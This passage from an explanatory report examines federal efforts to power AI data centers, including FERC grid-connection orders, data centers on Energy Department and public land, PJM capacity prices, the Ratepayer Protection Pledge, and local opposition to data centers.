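Projects that use the grid must also wait for a connection. Wright said that FERC had announced a way "yesterday" to move the projects that matter through its queue faster. He almost certainly meant orders FERC issued on the night of July 21, two days before the summit. They allowed MISO and SPP, which run the grid in much of the central United States, to fast-track certain power plants, according to *FERC approves grid operators’ requests to fast-track projects* (Tomich, 2025).

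New plants normally wait in line while engineers study how they would affect the grid. The grid operator MISO can now study up to 68 projects on a faster track through August 2027, but no more than ten a quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *MISO Approved to Expedite Power-Plant Review on Central US Grid* (2025). The environmental law group Earthjustice objected in *FERC Approves Expedited Energy Plan for Two Grid Operators* that the change would mostly benefit gas plants and put renewable projects at a disadvantage. FERC later upheld its approvals, but opponents have challenged them in court, Utility Dive reported.

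The fast tracks are for power plants, but in October 2025 Wright also directed FERC to write rules for connecting large users of power, such as data centers, to the grid. The commission began work on a rule and received more than 3,500 pages of comments, but decided a rule would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing terms for large users or change them within 60 days.

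FERC asked the operators to address five matters:

- faster applications and engineering studies
- protection for other customers against paying a data center's share of transmission costs
- terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for users that can cut their demand when the grid is short
- a way to study power plants together with the large users they will serve

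Wright welcomed the orders, but they fall short of the national rule he had sought. FERC took no action outside the territory of the regional operators, Bracewell (2026) noted, which leaves out much of the Southeast and West. Texas, which has an enormous queue of data center requests, is also left out because FERC lacks jurisdiction over most of its grid. In return, the orders shielded FERC, for now, from lawsuits over its authority, analysts told Bloomberg Law (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

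That authority is limited because states regulate sales to retail customers, which data centers usually are. PJM had proposed cutting power to large users without matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

On November 16, PJM proposed a single one-year review for both large users and power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Reviewing them together makes sense because a data center beside a new plant may put much less strain on the grid than either would alone. Five of the six operators have submitted reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). FERC must still rule on them, so the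 request Wright made in October 2025 has not yet brought developers faster connections.

### The Energy Department's sites

Wright's most concrete promise was about Energy Department land. He said the department had received 300 responses when it asked who wanted to build on its 16 sites, and would "permit them right away". The sites include national laboratories and former uranium enrichment plants, according to Energy Connects' *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers*. They already have some energy infrastructure, and a developer can deal with a single landlord.

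In his last days in office, President Biden had already ordered the Energy and Defense departments to pick federal sites to lease for data centers, according to Bisnow. Trump revoked Biden's order in his own permitting order but kept the policy of using federal land.

The 300 responses were also weaker evidence of demand than Wright suggested. They answered an April 2025 request for information, in which the department asked developers and the general public for ideas, and responding didn't commit anyone to build anything. When it announced the request, the department gave the end of 2027 as the target for starting operations (DOE, 2025).

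Leasing federal land is a federal action, so a data center there may need a NEPA review that the same building on private land would not need. McKinsey suggested that some developers may avoid federal land for this reason. Critics quoted in *Trump Administration Repurposes Federal Land* also warned that contaminated land at old nuclear sites needs extensive demolition and cleanup before construction.

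The day after the summit, DOE named the first four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked for separate proposals for each site in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*.

The clearest progress has been at Savannah River, where the government made plutonium for nuclear weapons. On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that manages the weapons stockpile, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease. Amentum would build a 1 GW data center and about 2 GW of generation, powered first by gas and later by nuclear. But NNSA (2026) cautioned that this was not a final lease and that the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews. The selection came almost a year after the site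 was named, which left a little over 17 months to agree on a lease, obtain the permits and build by the end of 2027.

The other three sites appear further behind. The Wilson Center's audit of progress through August 27, 2026, named a selected developer only for Savannah River. For Idaho, Oak Ridge and Paducah, the last clear milestone is the request for proposals.

The department's largest project, which was not among the first four, is at Portsmouth, Ohio. According to DOE's *Powering America's AI Future*, the department is working there with the investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generation for what would be the world's largest data center and power complex. The partners have broken ground, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centers or delivered megawatts nationwide attributable to the AI Action Plan by late August.

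Some supporters of deregulation dislike the whole approach. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute told E&E News that he did not want the Energy Department to "overshadow private rollout and development of the infrastructure". Officials choose which company gets each site, so the government is doing more than what Wright described on stage as getting "roadblocks out of the way", although the department can reply that private companies will pay for and own much of what they build. From the opposite political direction, AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that the public benefits of AI are too unclear to justify giving public land to technology companies.

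### Interior's public lands

Burgum's department controls far more land than Wright's, and Trump's permitting order directed both departments to offer sites for data centers. In June 2026 Interior's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved the first data center on its land, near Boulder City, Nevada. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites the order and gives the area as 88.5 acres.

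The approval was quick because the bureau treated the data center as a change to an existing project. In 2023 it had granted the developer, Townsite Solar 2, a right-of-way for a solar farm. According to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), the bureau now let the company replace the solar panels with a data center, batteries and backup generators, without a new environmental review or public comment period. Boulder City had already voted against having the project on city land. *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that residents were furious that the government had approved it without giving them a say.

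The shortcut soon failed. By early September, an administrative judge in Burgum's department had frozen the approval, finding that the bureau had probably acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" when it equated a data center with a solar farm. A few weeks later, the bureau asked for the approval to be set aside so that it could reconsider the application. Coleman had warned that a court could still find an environmental review inadequate, and here an Interior judge stepped in before the case had reached a court. An ordinary review would have taken longer at the start, but it might have given the developer a permit it could use.

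Groetzinger, who works for the conservation group Center for Western Priorities, points out a broader legal problem that could affect every data center on the bureau's land. The 1976 law on public lands lists pipelines, roads and power plants among the permitted uses of a right-of-way, but it doesn't list data centers. The bureau would probably have to rely on a clause covering other facilities "in the public interest", which no court has applied to a data center on public land. She argues that a lease, which the bureau usually uses for commercial projects, would be more suitable.

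The bureau has received at least 16 more proposals. In October it was reportedly considering one of them, a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho. Heatmap reported that the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club were planning a separate challenge to the Nevada approval, hoping to prevent more swaps like it.

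## Electricity bills, pollution and public opposition

Near the end of the July 2025 session, Burgum told developers that Trump was going to "let you operate off the grid". In the same answer, according to Speak's transcript, he said the country could build everything they were planning and still keep rates down for households and small businesses, because the new power plants would add to the supply. Rates would stay down only if supply grew at least as fast as the data centers' demand and the companies paid for the equipment they needed.

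### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can lower its neighbors' rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and power lines, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and charges everyone the same rate. Its fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, that falls to 8.3 cents. But if the utility must spend an extra $400 million a year to serve the data center, it rises to 11.7 cents. In this example, the neighbors gain only if the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year.

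Extra demand can raise the price of power that was already available, because the most expensive plant needed at a given hour generally sets the wholesale price for all of them. PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, also holds capacity auctions, in which plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every seller the price at which supply meets its needs. A small shortage can therefore increase the payment to every plant, including old ones whose costs have not changed.

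A data center that isn't connected to the grid would avoid most of this, though it would still compete for gas and turbines. Few data centers are likely to operate that way. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said in Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* that companies with their own plants generally still need a deal with a utility, particularly for when those plants aren't working.

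### The mid-Atlantic capacity auctions

PJM announced one set of auction results the day before the summit and has held two more auctions since.

| Auction | Period covered | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Shortfall against reliability target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | June 2026 to May 2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | None |
| December 2025 | June 2027 to May 2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | About 6.5 GW |
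| July 2026 | June 2028 to May 2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 6.8 GW |

The capacity price had been $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the latest auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at about $325 per megawatt per day, which comes to $16.4 billion over a year. At $28.92, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion. Customers do not pay the full auction total because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts.

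All three prices hit a cap that resulted from a complaint by the office of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, S&P Global (2025) reported. Modo Energy calculated in *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* (2026) that the latest price would have been $555 without the cap. New supply was supposed to protect customers, but so far the cap has protected them more.

High prices are meant to attract new plants, but the response has been weak. Although PJM (2025) headed its July 2025 announcement "Supply Responds to Price Signal", new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 megawatts of the total in July 2026 (PJM, 2026), less than a tenth of the shortfall. New Jersey's investigators blamed uncertainty about data center growth and about PJM's rules, which makes new plants a risky investment.

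PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 5,250 megawatts between the July and December 2025 auctions, and PJM (2025) attributed almost 5,100 megawatts of that increase to data centers. Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 total. He put their share over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, Utility Dive reported.

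Of the $6.5 billion that Bowring's firm linked to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that developers had yet to build, according to Utility Dive. Since developers routinely request more power than they will use, households may be paying to reserve capacity for projects that never open. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast.

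Data centers account for a much smaller share of the total wholesale bill than of capacity costs, which are only one part of it. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that they made up 9 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in the part of 2026 covered by the monitor's August report, while total costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion. Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros estimated in *Full of Cold Air* (2026) that errors in PJM's planning model would cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid. Data center demand and PJM's errors can both raise costs, since a badly designed auction can make a real increase in demand more expensive than necessary.

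### Prices across the country

The average American household paid 17.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2025, 6.1 percent more than a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. By August 2026 the price had risen about 3 percent, to 18.16 cents, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The commercial price, which covers small businesses and most data centers, rose 4.3 percent over the same 12 months. EIA expects the residential price to average 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027, up from 16.5 cents in 2024.

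Some of this is ordinary inflation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average rates for all customers, adjusted for inflation, rose 2.6 percent in 2025 to 3 percent above their 2019 level, according to Utility Dive. Almost all of the real increase since 2019 therefore came in 2025.

National studies give Burgum some support. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, found that prices tended to fall in states where demand grew, and that having many data centers did not seem to change this pattern. The researchers warned that PJM's recent experience might not follow it. Companies also like to build where power is cheap and plentiful, which would produce the same correlation even if data centers did nothing to lower prices.

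Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) found the same national correlation but concluded that proposed data centers had already raised prices in PJM and worsened shortages of grid equipment. A Georgia Tech working paper cited in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found that rates rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data center. E3, a consultancy, thought the question needed more study.

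In many places, other factors affect electricity prices more than data centers do. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) points to spending on stronger grids, recovery from storms and wildfires, and swings in natural gas prices. Between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices rose sharply in California and Maine. Adjusted for inflation, they fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada, three states with large data centers. Google's charitable arm funded the review, but Berkeley Lab's findings are similar.

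Gas is an awkward item on that list for the secretaries because a grid that relies on it for most of its new electricity will leave customers more exposed to jumps in its price. The wholesale price of gas was 47 percent higher in August 2025 than a year before.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In January 2026 Burgum and Wright's energy council intervened in PJM's market. The White House predicted in *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) that the intervention would lead to the largest development of power plants in American history, paid for by technology companies. By July PJM was planning a special auction to cover its shortfall, subject to FERC's approval.

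Trump took the idea nationwide on March 4, 2026, when Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), lists what they undertook to do:

- "build, bring, or buy" enough generation to meet their data centers' needs
- pay for all the power lines and other delivery equipment those data centers require
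- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them even for electricity they do not use
- invest in local communities and help grid operators keep the system reliable

The promise to pay for unused power is the most valuable one for other customers. Without it, a utility could build a plant for a data center, lose the data center's business and recover the cost from its remaining customers.

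The pledge is voluntary, although Trump had called it mandatory, and the proclamation provides no penalty for breaking it. A company could still make its promise binding by signing a contract with a utility under rates that state regulators approve. Peskoe doubted that utilities would insist that data centers pay the full cost, because utilities want to attract them and can spread the expense across other customers. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said that hundreds of state and local officials make the relevant decisions, so no single agreement in Washington can settle them.

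Bowring's more basic objection was that companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. Even if a company pays its own share of the capacity bill, its demand raises the auction price for everyone else. He wanted to keep data centers' demand out of the main auction by having them contract for their own plants or buy from a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

The White House expanded the pledge in July 2026, but *White House Expands Ratepayer Protection Pledge for AI Infrastructure* (Bordoloi, 2026) still described it as voluntary. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reported that Congress was working on legislation to protect customers from the same costs. A law could supply the enforcement that the pledge lacks.

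### Will data centers bring prices down?

In July 2026, Wright went further than the pledge and said that data centers would lower electricity prices. Objections came from the right as well as from environmentalists. *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, agreed with him that green energy policies had raised prices but called his claim about data centers "bewildering".

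Wright's claim makes more sense as a long-run prediction. If a data center pays for its own plants and also contributes to the existing grid, other customers' rates can fall, as the fixed-cost example shows. The problem is timing, because PJM has already set its capacity prices through May 2029 at nearly eleven times the 2024 level, and EIA expects the national residential price to rise again in 2027. Developers of new gas plants must wait several years for turbines. The administration is also discouraging wind and solar projects that could add supply sooner, and customers are paying to keep old coal plants open.

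*Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, from the environmental group NRDC, called for more clean energy and tighter management of data centers' demand. Managing demand may offer quicker relief, because a data center that can cut its electricity use during the few hours of highest demand reduces the need for new power plants.

### Wright's climate argument

Wright conceded on stage that carbon dioxide was warming the planet, but said this was not one of the world's five biggest problems. He credited cheap natural gas with the largest cuts in emissions in the United States and worldwide.

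The ranking is partly a value judgment, since it requires weighing future damage against present needs such as affordable energy. Climate researchers have challenged the evidence Wright uses to support it. Six days after the summit, his department published a report by five scientists he had chosen, who argued that warming might do less economic harm than commonly believed. In September 2025, more than 85 researchers led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M and Robert Kopp of Rutgers responded with a long review concluding that the report misrepresented the scientific literature and cited it selectively.

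Wright's case for gas is stronger in the United States, where replacing coal with gas has been a leading cause of the fall in power plant emissions since 2005. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 1 tonne. Running 1 GW of gas all year in place of coal cuts emissions by about 5 million tonnes, but running it alongside the coal plant to power a data center adds about 3.5 million. Wright wanted to build the gas plants and keep the coal plants open, so he could not count on gas to cut emissions as much as before. Leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, also reduce the advantage of gas over coal.

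On July 22, 2025, the day before the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the opposite course, calling on every major technology company to power all its data centers with renewable energy by 2030. Companies can nominally meet such a target by buying as much renewable power over a year as they consume, while still drawing on gas at night. To stop using gas entirely, they would need storage or other clean sources for the hours when wind and sun are scarce. Wright's objection about reliability is strongest for those hours.

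The Ratepayer Protection Pledge covers the cost of power but has no conditions on pollution or water, so a company can honor it while powering its data center from a gas plant beside it.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI had already done something similar in South Memphis, Tennessee. It opened a data center called Colossus there in 2024 and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not supply enough power quickly. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, none of which had an air pollution permit.

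Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center argued that the Clean Air Act contained no exemption for machines of this size. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry nearby. Air tests commissioned by the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the law center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main component of smog.

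That month the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue. On July 2, three weeks before the summit, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2, 2027, and local groups appealed. The permit did not resolve whether xAI had broken the law by running turbines without one earlier. xAI then installed more turbines for a second data center just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also allowed temporary units to start without a permit. Residents of South Memphis were still protesting in March 2026, when xAI signed Trump's pledge.

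Memphis illustrates a risk of Burgum's advice to put the power plant next to the data center. Doing so can spare other customers some of the cost, but it may put the exhaust close to people's homes.

### Opposition from the summit to the ballot box

On the eve of the summit, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups issued a People's AI Action Plan. They argued that lobbyists for "Big Tech and Big Oil" should not write the rules for AI, and asked for a policy that put workers, families, clean air and water first. The joint statement of principles does not explain how to power the data centers the country builds. Most of the signers were advocacy groups, so it is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

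At an Amazon Web Services event in June 2026, Wright said there was "nothing wrong" with critics of data centers and that he wanted to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs, 2026, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*). By July, some developers had canceled major projects after facing local resistance, and the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that opposition could make data centers riskier to finance.

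On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and nearly all went against the industry, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organized, so these places are not a random sample. But local governments control much of the zoning that a data center needs, so faster federal permits would not get a project past a local ban. In March, Inside Climate News had described concerns about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Projects that supply their own power can also face opposition. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, residents fought a proposed data center with its own gas plant before the developer withdrew it.
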